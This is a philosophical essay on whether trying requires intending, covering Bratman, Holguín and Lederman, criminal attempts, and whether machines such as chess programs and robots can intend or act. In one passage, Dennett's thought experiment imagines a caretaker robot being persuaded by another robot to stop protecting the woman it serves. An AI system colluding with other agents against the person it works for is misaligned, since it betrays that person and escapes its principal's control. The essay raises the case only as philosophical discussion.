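Donald Davidson described a typist who is trying to make ten carbon copies at once and doubts he will manage it. Some philosophers, including Grice, held that a person who intends to do something must believe that he will do it. On that view, the typist is trying to make ten copies without intending to. Bratman didn't want to rely on that view, because he thought people can intend to do something without believing that they will. For example, he might intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home but not believe that he will, because he knows he often forgets once he is on his bicycle.

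Bratman's own example, from 1984, begins with a man playing a video game that requires guiding a missile into a target. He is good at the game, but it is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He wants to hit the target, steers towards it, and hits it in the way he was trying to. Bratman thinks that the man hits it intentionally, and so far we can also say that he intended to hit it.

Now the man, who is ambidextrous, plays a second such game at the same time, using one hand for each. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He was trying just as hard to hit each, with equal skill and equally little confidence. So if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2. So far this raises no problem, since he might have hit both.

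Finally, Bratman supposes that the games are linked so that the player cannot hit both targets. If he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. The player knows this. He also knows that there is a reward for hitting either target and that each is hard to hit, so he decides that the better chance of hitting one is worth the risk of a shutdown. He plays both games again, tries to hit each target, and hits target 1.

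If trying to hit a target requires intending to hit it, the player intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2 while knowing that he can't do both, which Bratman thinks would be irrational. People form intentions largely to coordinate what they do, so they have to be able to combine their intentions into a single plan that could succeed if their beliefs are true. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. Since the player's strategy is reasonable, Bratman concludes that the player doesn't have both intentions, and that he has neither, because his attitude to each target is the same.

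Bratman used the case to argue against what he called the Simple View, that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. If he describes the case correctly, it is also a counterexample to the view that trying to do something requires intending to do it.

One might object that the player is only trying to hit one target or the other. Bratman agrees that this would be true of someone who aimed a single gun at two targets standing close together. It may also be true of a chess program whose knight attacks a queen and a rook at once, since the program will take whichever piece the opponent leaves. But in the video games, the player uses each hand to guide a missile at a different target. If target 1 swerves, he adjusts the missile aimed at it, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1.

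Bratman thinks that the player does intend something. He may intend to *try* to hit each target, or to hit target 1 if he can and target 2 if he can. So Bratman's example is compatible with the view that trying always requires some intention. But an intention to try can't explain what trying is, because anyone who wants to know what the player intends would already have to understand trying. (Bratman uses such intentions in an account of intentional action, where this is not a problem.)

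### Whether it is irrational to try for both

Hugh McCann replied that if intending to hit both targets is open to a charge of irrationality, so is trying for both. The player has made hitting each target a goal, and he knows he can't hit both. If this is irrational, then he is irrational for trying, whatever he intends. If it isn't, because pursuing both goals improves his chances, the same reason should excuse having both intentions. Either way, we have no reason to deny that he intends to hit each target.

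Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, makes a similar reply and adds that the player may not be trying to hit each target. Suppose we remove the link, so that hitting both targets is possible, and the player wins only if he hits both. He would still guide one missile towards each target, one with each hand. But he would only be trying to hit both together, and hitting target 1 alone would not be even a partial success. So guiding a missile towards a target isn't the same as trying to hit it. Ludwig thinks the player in Bratman's version is better described as trying to hit one or the other, which he can also rationally intend.

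This does show that we can't infer what someone is trying to do from which way he steers. But Ludwig's variant works because hitting target 1 alone would earn the player nothing. In Bratman's game it earns him the reward, and he would be right to regard it as a success.

Ludwig also argues that trying has to be consistent for the same reason as intending, because both aim to change the world to match their content. But a desire is also satisfied when the world comes to match it, and desires can conflict without irrationality. Bratman demands that intentions be consistent for the further reason that people build plans on them. A student might apply for two scholarships, knowing that the rules forbid anyone to win both. She seems to be trying to win each, and that isn't irrational. It would be irrational for her to plan her year around winning the first and also around winning the second. This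 difference between trying and planning favours Bratman, though it won't convince someone who thinks that the student, too, is only trying to win one or the other.

### Pushing a wall that won't fall

Holguín and Lederman give counterexamples that involve only one goal. A man who is certain that he can't push over a brick wall can still try to, perhaps for exercise or to prove that he isn't strong enough. He doesn't seem to intend to push it over, and he may strongly want it to stay up because people inside would die if it fell.

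Some philosophers reply that he is only acting as if he were trying. Holguín and Lederman ask us to imagine that he is demonstrating the wall to shareholders of the company that builds it. If he were only pretending to try to push it over, the demonstration would be a fraud. And if the wall did fall, it would be strange for him to say he hadn't been trying to push it over.

In another of their examples, someone plays chess against a friend who is much better and will win 99 times out of 100. The friend would be devastated to lose, but equally devastated to discover that the weaker player wasn't trying his hardest. So the weaker player should try his hardest to win, although he doesn't want to win and hopes he won't. Holguín and Lederman think he clearly doesn't intend to win either.

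Ludwig replies to such cases that a person can rationally intend to do something he believes is impossible, if intending it has some point apart from success. If the man has a good reason to try to push the wall over, and trying requires intending, he has a good reason to intend to push it over. It sounds odd to say that he intends this, but Ludwig explains the oddness much as Grice explained the oddness of "tried". Someone who says "I intend to do it" normally suggests that he has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Ludwig's reply is consistent, but it assumes that trying requires intending, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

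Whether the weaker chess player intends to win depends on what role an intention must play. Bratman's runner intends to get to the track by nine, so he works out how to get there, uses his beliefs about where the track is to guide him when the time comes, and avoids making conflicting plans. The chess player likewise works out how to win and uses his beliefs about the game to guide his moves. But he might also have booked a table to celebrate his friend's victory, which conflicts with winning. If finding and taking the means to an end is enough for intending it, he intends to win. Bratman, who ties intentions to plans, can say that he is trying to win without intending to.

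### Intention as a guide

Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele think that trying requires intending. In 1992 they developed an account of what an intention does once someone has begun to act. An intention to raise an arm starts the process that normally raises it, keeps the process going and guides it. If the arm drifts to one side, the agent corrects it because it isn't where he intended it to be. Trying is the process that the intention starts and guides. As Ludwig describes their view, this process sometimes extends to the body's movement or perhaps further, and when it succeeds it is the same event as the action. In the patient whose arm the doctor is holding, the process begins normally but stops short.

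O'Shaughnessy had drawn a different conclusion from such failures. If a paralysed person tries to move and no muscle contracts, his trying seems to be purely inner, an act of the will. In a passage quoted in *Trying and mental causation*, O'Shaughnessy called every intentional bodily movement "the surface tip" of an event that extends back into the brain. Adams and Mele don't need a separate act of will, because on their account the intention and the process it guides already fill that role.

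Ludwig goes further and denies that trying is a kind of event. On his account, "Anna tried to open the door" is short for "Anna did something with the intention of opening the door", and trying is no more a kind of event than "doing something" is. He points out that we can speak of her openings of the door but not of her tryings to open it. The paralysed person is a harder case because he seems to have done nothing. Ludwig replies that "did something" doesn't have to report an action, since people also do things such as snoring and falling down. The phrase can therefore cover starting to carry out an intention, even when no movement follows.

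Ludwig thinks this account also explains why the burglar who tries to open a door isn't trying to set off the alarm, since he doesn't intend to. But setting it off isn't his goal either, so the example isn't evidence that trying requires an intention.

Adams and Mele's account raises a question about the torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship. Some state of its mechanism starts its turns and corrects them when they go wrong. If any state that guides behaviour in this way is an intention, the torpedo has one. If an intention has to be something more, such as part of a plan, then a state that isn't an intention can guide behaviour towards an outcome, and showing that this isn't trying requires a further argument.

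### Spiders and idle tongues

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs might make the same movements with the same effects, but only the first spider is moving them itself. Frankfurt concluded that the difference between acting and merely moving is not peculiar to humans and can't depend on abilities that spiders lack.

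Frankfurt explained the difference by guidance. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when some mechanism would compensate if anything pushed the behaviour off course, even if the mechanism never has to intervene. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with his car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he would correct it if necessary. Frankfurt also requires the guidance to be the agent's own. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but it happens in his body and is not something he does.

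Frankfurt was explaining action in general and didn't analyze trying, but his account is easy to extend to it. A spider climbs the side of a bath, slips back, and starts again where the surface is rougher. Most people would say it is trying to get out, and they wouldn't first need to decide whether spiders have intentions.

O'Shaughnessy found actions without intentions in people as well. A man may notice that he has been idly moving his tongue around in his mouth. He didn't intend to do this under any description, and he wasn't aware of it until then. But it wasn't a twitch, because when he notices it he simply stops, as he would stop any other activity. O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts. He thought they involve the will and, according to Ludwig, later held that a trying precedes every bodily action. But even if the man acts without an intention, he isn't moving his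 tongue towards any outcome, so it is hard to say what he is trying to do. The example therefore supports action without intention better than it supports trying without intention.

Bratman mentions a more useful case in a footnote. Someone unexpectedly throws him a ball, and he reaches up and catches it. He catches it intentionally, unlike a person who merely blinks as the ball approaches, but he suspects that he may have had no intention to do anything. If he had dropped the ball, he would have tried to catch it and failed. Bratman leaves open whether he had an intention, because a standing intention to protect himself from flying objects might explain the catch.

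A defender of the stricter views can similarly say that the spider has a simple intention to get out of the bath. Holguín and Lederman reject the claim that trying always requires intending, but they are sympathetic to something close to this view. They suggest that when an animal tries to do something, this may often be good evidence of what it believes, wants and intends. People can be exceptions because, presumably unlike spiders, they can think about the effects of trying itself, such as the exercise they will get from pushing a wall.

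### Attempts in criminal law

If someone trains hard and buys a ticket to Nepal, but a pandemic forces her to cancel, has she tried to climb Everest? Holguín and Lederman think it depends on who is asking. She would mislead a stranger who wants to hear about the mountain if she said yes. But if she had promised a friend that she would try, she could fairly tell him that she tried. A criminal court can't let the answer depend on who is asking, because it has to decide whether to punish someone.

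The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 to guide state legislatures. Under section 5.01, someone who has not yet finished what he planned is guilty of an attempt only if he purposely took a "substantial step" towards the crime and that step strongly corroborates his criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the intended victim can be enough. The Code defines acting purposely as having something as one's conscious object, so behaviour that merely tends towards a criminal outcome doesn't qualify.

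This can make an attempt harder to prove than the completed crime. Suppose a man fires into an occupied house for fun. If he kills someone, he may be guilty of murder under the Code, because it covers recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life. If he misses everyone, he may be guilty of some lesser offence but not of attempted murder, because he neither had the purpose of killing anyone nor believed that he would. When nobody has died, whether he deserves punishment as a would-be killer depends far more on his purpose. Purpose also distinguishes people preparing a crime from innocent people who do the same things, since few people who buy petrol and matches plan to burn down a house.

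The Code doesn't always require purpose for an attempt. If a crime requires a certain result, someone who has done everything he thinks necessary can be guilty of an attempt because he believed the result would follow. A man might put a bomb on a plane to kill one passenger, believing that it will kill all of them. If the bomb fails to go off, he is guilty of attempting to murder the others too. In the ordinary sense he wasn't trying to kill them, and he might have been glad if they had survived. So although the law usually requires more than guided behaviour, it also counts some acts as attempts when the person wasn't trying to bring about the result.

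To explain why attempts may be punished, Gideon Yaffe's *Attempts* (2010) defends the principle that if a legislature may rightly criminalise doing something, it may rightly criminalise trying to do it. This is plausible only if the person who tries shares the fault of the person who succeeds. Yaffe therefore analyses trying as commitment by an intention that guides what the person does. The person's intention has to commit him to everything that the completed crime involves. Roughly, he would complete the crime if he had the ability and the opportunity, didn't change his mind and didn't slip up in carrying it out.

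Suppose a man shoots at a shape under a blanket, believing it is his sleeping enemy when it is actually a pillow. Although he couldn't have killed anyone by shooting at it, his intention committed him to a killing and guided his aim, which is enough for an attempt on Yaffe's account. An automatic gun that fires at anything shaped like a person might shoot the same pillow. Its behaviour would be guided in the sense that it follows its target, but if it has no intention, nothing commits it to a killing.

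This is a good reason for the law to require an intention, but a weaker reason to think that trying always requires one. Holguín and Lederman explicitly set the legal notion aside as different from theirs. Bratman makes a related point about intentional action. We say that the runner wears down the heirloom shoes intentionally because we want to hold people responsible for damage they foresee, but this doesn't change what he intends. Similarly, our interest in blame may explain what counts as a criminal attempt, but not when a spider or a chess program is trying.

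### When a system's intentions are in doubt

The spectator who says that the chess program tried to win the queen by offering a pawn may have no idea whether programs have intentions. If trying to win the queen requires intending to win it, she shouldn't say that the program tried until she has settled that question. She can report that it pushed the pawn and took the queen, and that a person who intended to win the queen would have made the same moves, but "it tried" would imply that the program had an intention, which is what she doubts. How serious this problem is depends on the theory of intention. If she accepts Dennett's intentional stance as an account of intentions, successfully predicting the program's moves by attributing intentions to it may resolve her doubt. If she accepts Lynne Rudder Baker's claim that agents must be able to form intentions, and thinks that machines can't,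 she has to deny that it tried.

If she already thinks that the program intends to play well, the view that trying requires only some intention lets her say that it was trying to win the queen without attributing a separate intention about the queen. But the view doesn't help her if she doubts that the program has any intentions at all.

If guided behaviour is enough for trying, she can test the claim by changing the position, as the opponent did with the trapped knight. She also has to check that the guidance belongs to the program. The computer's fan speeds up when the processor gets hot, but nobody would say that the chess program is therefore trying to keep cool. And if she accepts Anscombe's condition that only creatures with sensation can try to get things, she will have to deny that the program tries, even if trying doesn't require intention.

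The cases of the wall and the insecure friend give her little reason to choose this last view for a chess program, because the people in them have reasons for trying that aren't reasons for succeeding, and an ordinary chess program has no such reasons. Holguín and Lederman tentatively suggest that when a rational agent's reasons for trying are all reasons for succeeding as well, trying does go together with intending. So someone can agree with them about the man at the wall and still hold that the program can't try to win the queen without intending to. Frankfurt's spider is a much closer comparison. Philosophers disagree over whether its guidance of its own legs already amounts to a simple intention, but both sides can agree that it is trying to get out of the bath.

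## The argument that computers cannot intend, and the replies

If trying to win the queen requires intending to win it, and computers can't form intentions, then the chess program never tried. Baker (1981) argues in *Why Computers Can't Act* that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines lack this perspective, so they are not agents. She adds that computers can't lie, because lying involves an intent to deceive, and that they can't be malevolent, make assertions or promises, or even try to avoid mistakes. People now argue about whether language models can make assertions or promises.

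The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Baker calls it "simply a matter of definition" that agents can form intentions. This is harmless if "agent" is just her word for a being that can form them. But then saying that a computer isn't an agent only means that it can't form intentions, and it might still try to do things. To rule that out, she also needs the claim that trying to avoid mistakes entails intending to conform to some rule, which she states but doesn't defend. Someone who thinks that trying takes only guided behaviour can accept all three of her premises and still say that the program tried to win the queen.

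Baker allows that dogs do things intentionally, in a sense she takes from Norman Malcolm, although they can't entertain propositions and so can't form the thoughts that "full-fledged agency" requires. But if a dog can do things intentionally without being an agent, showing that computers aren't agents doesn't support her conclusion that they "cannot engage in intentional behavior of any kind".

### Thinking "I shall"

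Baker uses Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intending. On his view, to intend to go home is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall go home". The thought has to connect the person with the action in a practical way that can move him to do it. A prediction is not enough, since a prisoner may be certain that the guards will take him home on Friday without intending to go. The thought doesn't have to be in words, since people often intend to get to a lecture on time without saying so, even silently. But each person has to think of himself in a particular way.

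Baker explains this with a story about J. Johnson, a New York millionaire. Someone abducts him, hits him on the head and leaves him by a road in Vermont. He forgets his past and scrapes a living on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that mismanagement has ruined J. Johnson's financial empire. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't.

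Johnson can have either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, even though both are about him. The same is true if we replace the name with a description. When Oedipus orders people to find the killer of Laius, he doesn't realise that he is telling them to find himself. "I" picks out the thinker without describing him, and no name or description can do this. This is what Baker means by calling the first-person perspective irreducible.

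Baker thinks that intending requires the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Suppose Johnson reads that J. Johnson's family wants him home and thinks that J. Johnson ought to go, but doesn't realize that he is J. Johnson. He will stay on the farm. To intend to go home, he has to think of himself as the one who would go. Baker argues that even when Jake intends Dan to go home, Jake intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to go. She also thinks that every intention depends on other first-person beliefs. To intend to make the world safe for democracy, Woodrow Wilson had to believe that he was in a position to influence other nations, and he couldn't have believed that his future was already fixed regardless of his intentions.

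### Whether a computer can have a first-person perspective

For the sake of argument, Baker grants that computers have thoughts in the very weak sense of having internal states whose content a sentence can express. But she thinks a computer's "I" is just another name for the computer. A computer can print "I am in state S", and the "I" will refer to that computer. In the same way, the "me" on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me" refers to the poison, and nobody thinks the poison is self-conscious.

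Baker argues that nobody could write a program that produced a first-person perspective. Programs apply rules to information, and no rule leads from third-person facts about someone to a belief that he would express with "I". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. People do draw such conclusions, but in such varied circumstances that she thinks looking for rules that govern them is futile. They also need some first-person beliefs to start from. If Oedipus had believed nothing about himself as himself, he could never have discovered that he had killed Laius. So no inference could give a first-person perspective to something that had none.

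That seems right, but it applies equally to people. A child doesn't infer her first-person perspective from third-person facts. It may come from the way her brain grows. So an engineer might not need a rule that leads to the first "I" thought. She might instead build a machine in which some states played that role from the start. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Baker's Argument*, a teaching page on the paper, raises a similar objection, that the issue is whether small, precise procedures could produce a first-person perspective, not whether a programmer could write them. The page concedes that nobody knows the answer, or even has a clear idea of what a first-person perspective is.

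Baker argues that better hardware wouldn't succeed where programming fails, because people are immune to a kind of error that machines can make. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may actually be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. It would make no sense to tell her that it is really Ralph's. But a computer, Q, could correctly answer third-person questions about itself and another computer, R, yet answer as if it were R whenever a question calls for "I". A self-conscious being couldn't make this mistake about itself, so Baker concludes that machines lack the first-person perspective.

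This example is less convincing than the heartburn example. A brain injury might make a patient say "I" when he means the man in the next bed. Baker would presumably say that only his speech was damaged and that he still thought of himself correctly. To treat Q differently, she has to assume that no such thought lies behind its answers, which is what the example was supposed to show. Some machines also seem to have a sort of immunity. If a computer's only heat sensor is inside its own case and nobody has tampered with the wiring, it can be wrong about its temperature, but it can't mistake another computer's temperature for its own. Baker could reply that this is no more self-consciousness than a self-defrosting refrigerator has, since the refrigerator just defrosts something that happens to be itself. I think anyone would agree about the refrigerator, but then immunity to this kind of error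 can't be what makes people self-conscious.

Baker declines to say what a machine would have to do to prove her wrong. Any such list would have to describe the machine in the third person, and she concludes from Johnson's case that third-person descriptions always leave out the first-person perspective. In a footnote she contrasts her position with Dennett's. He holds that we *may* describe any system as having beliefs and desires if that is convenient, whereas she holds that we *must* attribute first-person beliefs to some beings, such as people, to understand them. She thinks that describing a computer's states will never require attributing first-person beliefs to it. For example, a chess program has to keep track of which side it is playing, but the label "White" is enough for that.

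### Acting without first-person beliefs

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that such labels can be enough for action. They reject the claim that every explanation of an action is incomplete without a first-person attitude. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table because someone is about to shoot him. The usual explanation is that he believes François is in danger, believes "I am François", and concludes "I am in danger". Cappelen and Dever leave out the last two steps. On their account, François ducks because he believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks.

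The obvious objection is that François may have lost his memory, like Johnson. If he heard that someone was about to shoot François, he might stay in his chair and wonder who François was. But Cappelen and Dever need only one possible agent who can act without the belief "I am François", and they don't claim that people never need it. They imagine a world in which a god causes every movement. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger and wants François to be safe. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François". Human beings may often need this further belief before they act, but it doesn't follow that every agent must.

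A robot called Robbie is closer to the chess program. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and GPS signals to build a map of the world with the earth's centre as its origin. Robbie appears on the map as just another object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, it finds the book nearest to R, closes the distance between R and the book, and uses its limbs to move the book to the table. Cappelen and Dever accept that, so far, Robbie may only be carrying out commands. They then give it goals, which are maps of how the world should be. When Robbie's map of the actual world becomes similar enough to a goal map, it starts to change the world to match that goal. They think it is hard to see why this isn't real action, and they challenge anyone who disagrees to say what is missing without begging the question.

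Baker could reply that Robbie lacks the thought "I shall put the book on the table". But that only repeats her account of intending. Robbie's representation of R putting the book on the table already controls its limbs, and she hasn't explained why a representation with this role has to be first-personal to be an intention. Still, the example doesn't prove that any actual robot has intentions. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that Robbie has beliefs, so the example won't persuade someone who doubts that a labelled map amounts to a set of beliefs.

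Cappelen and Dever suspect that much ordinary human action works in a similar way. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon changes at a constant rate. He needn't have any beliefs about tangents, since his body only has to respond to how the ball appears to move. Similarly, how someone has to reach for a book depends on where she is in relation to it, but it doesn't follow that she has to represent where she is. They admit that this is an armchair suspicion.

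### A less demanding account of intending

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) tries to concede as much to Baker as possible, and even strengthens her argument. Her premise that machines lack a first-person perspective might be true only of the machines of 1981, which wouldn't show that computers *can't* act, so he takes her to mean that machines necessarily lack one. He also agrees that nobody who builds robots could sensibly claim at present that the robots are conscious. He disagrees with her about what intending requires.

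Berkich imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree", the delay would very likely kill him. Berkich thinks Thog climbs simply because he believes it will get him away from the tiger. This objection is weaker than it looks, because on Castañeda's view intending is a disposition to have the thought, and being disposed to think something takes no time.

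But Thog does fit a different account of intending, which Berkich takes from Davidson. On this account, Thog climbs with the intention of escaping if he favours escaping, believes he will escape by climbing, and climbs because of these attitudes. The attitudes must also cause his action in the right way. Suppose, for example, that Smith boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to fly to England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's attitudes caused him to board the plane, but he reached England only by accident.

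Davidson's account concerns the intention with which someone acts, which is the kind the spectator attributes to the program by saying that it pushed the pawn to win the queen. The account doesn't mention the first person. Davidson would not have extended it to robots, since he thought that not even animals have beliefs.

Baker could reply that Thog's belief is first-personal, because he believes that *he* will escape. Berkich answers that this could mean two things. Thog might think "by climbing, I will escape", which would require self-consciousness. Or he might believe, of the creature that is Thog, that it will escape by climbing, which requires only some representation of that creature. Yet Johnson has beliefs of this second kind about J. Johnson, and they don't make him leave the farm and go home. So Berkich needs to explain how Thog's belief can make him climb.

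Baker's later work suggests an explanation. Berkich recounts that Baker came to distinguish the robust first-person perspective of persons from a rudimentary one that infants and many animals have. A dog that has buried a bone might reason roughly as follows: want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there. This reasoning contains no term for the dog. The dog is automatically at the centre of her own world, so she can't be in Johnson's position of knowing about a certain dog and not realising that she is that dog. Baker thought this was enough for a minimal kind of agency. Berkich suggests extending it to machines, which Baker had not done. The chess program's calculations have the same form if they go from the position of the knight to a pawn move without any thought about the program.

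He also argues that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She seems to think of a program as like the plastic disk that steers a child's wind-up car, whose route is set by notches that somebody has to cut. But programs can take in information through sensors, learn by trial and error, evolve through mutation, and write other programs, as if the disk cut new notches in itself whenever the car met an obstacle. Berkich's example is the two Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

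The point about programming is a weaker reply to Baker than the example of the dog. A rover's sensors give it more facts about the rover, but Baker claimed that no number of such facts amounts to a first-person belief. Oedipus had many facts about himself without realizing they were about him. If the rovers intend anything, it is because intending doesn't require the robust first-person perspective.

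### The thirsty lawn

Berkich notes that sceptics often regard a machine's agency as at most derived from its designer's. The American philosopher John Searle drew a similar distinction about intentionality in general, using three examples that Jafarov (2019) discusses in *Intentionality and Perception*. When Searle says "I am thirsty" after a day without a drink, he reports a real desire for water, which has *intrinsic* intentionality. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is using a metaphor for its capacity to absorb water. The lawn has no intentionality, though we can talk *as if* it had. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" only because French speakers use it that way, so Searle calls its intentionality *derived*.

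It isn't obvious how Searle would classify a chess program. According to the lecture notes in SIUE's *Searle*, a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most an intentionality that depends on that of its programmers. That would group it with a French sentence, which really does mean something. But elsewhere Searle called talk of what computers perceive and do "at best metaphorical", which would group the program with a lawn that is called thirsty but isn't.

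Searle also argues that we have to draw the line somewhere. Someone could say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom by "ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance". If we say that computers literally act, he warns, we will have to say the same of the water, and then "everything is mental", because everything follows the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule or trying to carry out some project.

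Jafarov sides with Searle on the larger issue but thinks this warning is unfair to Dennett. Dennett had considered a lectern that apparently believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He saw no reason to attribute this desire to it, because we can already predict from physics that it will stay where it is. The same is true of the water, since anyone who knows the slope can predict its course. Water also stops in the first hollow it can't flow out of and never climbs a little to get further down, whereas a chess program will give up a pawn to win a queen.

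### The robot's arm

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if I subtract the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised my arm. Searle answered that my intention caused it to go up. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we make the same distinction about robots. A technician may lift a robot's arm to check its alignment, as a doctor might lift a patient's. A short circuit may jerk it upwards, as an epileptic seizure might jerk a person's. The robot doesn't raise its arm in either case. So either robots have intentions, or intention isn't what distinguishes raising an arm from the arm's going up.

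Searle could say that robots act only in the sense in which the wind uproots a tree. Hauser agrees that the wind acts in this weak sense, but he uses side effects to argue that robots do more. Suppose a robot flips a switch, which turns on a light and alerts a prowler. A person who did this without knowing about the prowler would have aimed to turn on the light, but not to alert the prowler. Hauser thinks the same is true of the robot.

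His other example is his own computer, which runs the old operating system MS-DOS. When he enters the print command, it initialises his printer, "or tries to", since he often forgets to switch the printer on. The printer is east of the computer, so initialising it also sends electric signals east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still initialise it. Hauser concludes that the computer acts under the description "initialise the printer" and not under "send signals east". This is the same mark of intentionality we found in the burglar, who tries to open the door but not to set off the alarm.

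Hauser answers the warning about water by saying that some of our talk about machines is more figurative than the rest. "DOS recognized the print command" sounds like a plain report, while "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" is obviously figurative. The computer behaves very much like something that recognises commands and only a little like something that hates its owner. Searle has to treat both remarks as metaphors, and he would also have to deny that adding machines add and that the chess computer Deep Thought really played chess. Hauser can accept that DOS recognises commands, that adding machines add and that Deep Thought played chess, without accepting that water tries to reach the bottom of the hill.

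In a reply to the paper, Keith Gunderson granted that machines like these act but denied that they have the mental properties their actions seem to indicate, because we are convinced that they aren't conscious. He concluded that action can occur without a mind. Hauser answered that what the machines do gives us a reason to attribute mental properties to them, and that doubts about consciousness aren't enough to override it. Someone who wants to say that the chess program tried, but not that it intended anything, may prefer Gunderson's position to Searle's.

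Searle could still object that the robot's aims belong to the people who made it. Hauser himself says that alerting the prowler isn't the robot's aim because nobody designed and programmed it to do that. He replies that which program a computer is running depends on its internal state, such as which diskette is in the drive. But this doesn't fully settle what the program aims at. If someone plugged a different device into the printer's socket, the computer would presumably send it the same signals, much as the torpedo follows a noisy decoy. So its behaviour fits "send signals to this socket" at least as well as "initialise the printer", and to choose between them we may have to ask what the programmers wanted.

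### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett asked whether human beings differ in this respect. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine with a device for accepting quarters. A quarter and the right kind of metal slug both put the device into the same state, but we call it a mistake when a slug does it. He then imagined moving the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines couldn't distinguish the two coins. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, the same state now registers a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

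The machine's state is now about a different coin because people have chosen the machine for a different job, even though nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks that if it had arrived in Panama by mistake, accepting the first quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, although the locals might soon have noticed how useful the machine was.

Searle could accept all of this, because he thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality. So Dennett gives him a harder case, in which a woman who wants to sleep until 2401 builds a robot to carry her and keep her alive. She can't guide it while she sleeps, so it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may form alliances with other robots, and one of them may even persuade it to stop protecting her. According to Searle, the robot still has only derived intentionality, because she built it for her own purposes. But the biologist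 Richard Dawkins had described animals, including humans, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived from the woman's, then by the same reasoning ours is derived from natural selection.

When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signaled a fly, or correctly signaled only a small dark moving thing. We can try to decide which by asking what the signal was useful for in the frog's evolution. If that supports both answers equally well, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which is correct. He thinks the same is true of human thoughts, and that the thinker has no special authority to settle the matter. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept.

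Jafarov replies that Dennett uses "derived" in two senses. French speakers gave their sentence a meaning, and the franchise gave the vending machine a job. Natural selection produced our brains, but it has no purposes to assign them. So it may explain where our intentionality came from without making it derived in the way the sentence's meaning is. Searle would probably object here too, since he regards mental states as biological features of the brain. He could accept that they evolved, as digestion did, and still insist that they are intrinsic.

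This is a good reply to the claim that our thoughts are derived the way sentences are. Dennett himself stresses that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But the reply doesn't explain why the robot's plans are only derived. The woman gave it the job of protecting her, but nobody told it to make an alliance with a particular robot in the twenty-third century. To deny that the robot really plans this, Searle would have to say that, whatever its history, it lacks something brains have.

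Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was criticising, thought that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was first switched on but could acquire some by learning. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's view requires a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the later period in which it can be mistaken, and he doubted that there was one.

The chess program's goals came from its programmers, but that alone doesn't show it isn't trying to win the queen. A taxi driver heads for the airport only because his passenger asked him to, but he is still trying to get there. Searle would probably answer that the driver has made the passenger's goal his own by intending to reach the airport, which he thinks the program can't do.

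## Objections of the 1980s: irrational people, lookup tables and thermostats

Baker and Searle thought machines lack something people have. Other critics attacked Dennett's standard itself, on which a system is a believer if attributing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts its behavior. Some thought people are too irrational to meet this standard. Others objected that far too many things meet it, including a thermostat and a machine that only looks up its answers.

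### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

A boy selling lemonade gives a customer two cents too little in change. If the customer had to assume that the boy was rational, she would look for a belief or desire that made sense of this. Perhaps he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or is trying to cheat her. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), first published in the early 1980s, says this is not how anyone reasons. His own first thought would be that the boy isn't yet good at doing sums in his head.

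If we assume that an agent is rational, we can misread its mistake as an attempt at something else. To say that the boy was trying to give the right change and got it wrong, we have to credit him with a goal and with reasoning that serves it badly. The same problem arises when a chess program leaves its queen where a pawn can take it. An opponent who assumes that the program plays perfectly will look for a trap, and will never conclude that it was trying to keep its queen and blundered.

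Dennett claimed that when someone makes a mistake, we doubt their rationality only as a last resort. Stich thinks this is true only of mistakes that we can't imagine making ourselves. He describes a factory worker called Otto, who has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He later says that he hadn't forgotten the instruction, that he noticed the flashing and that nothing had distracted him. He claims that the idea of getting everyone out simply didn't enter his head. Nobody would accept this, and we would look for a hidden motive.

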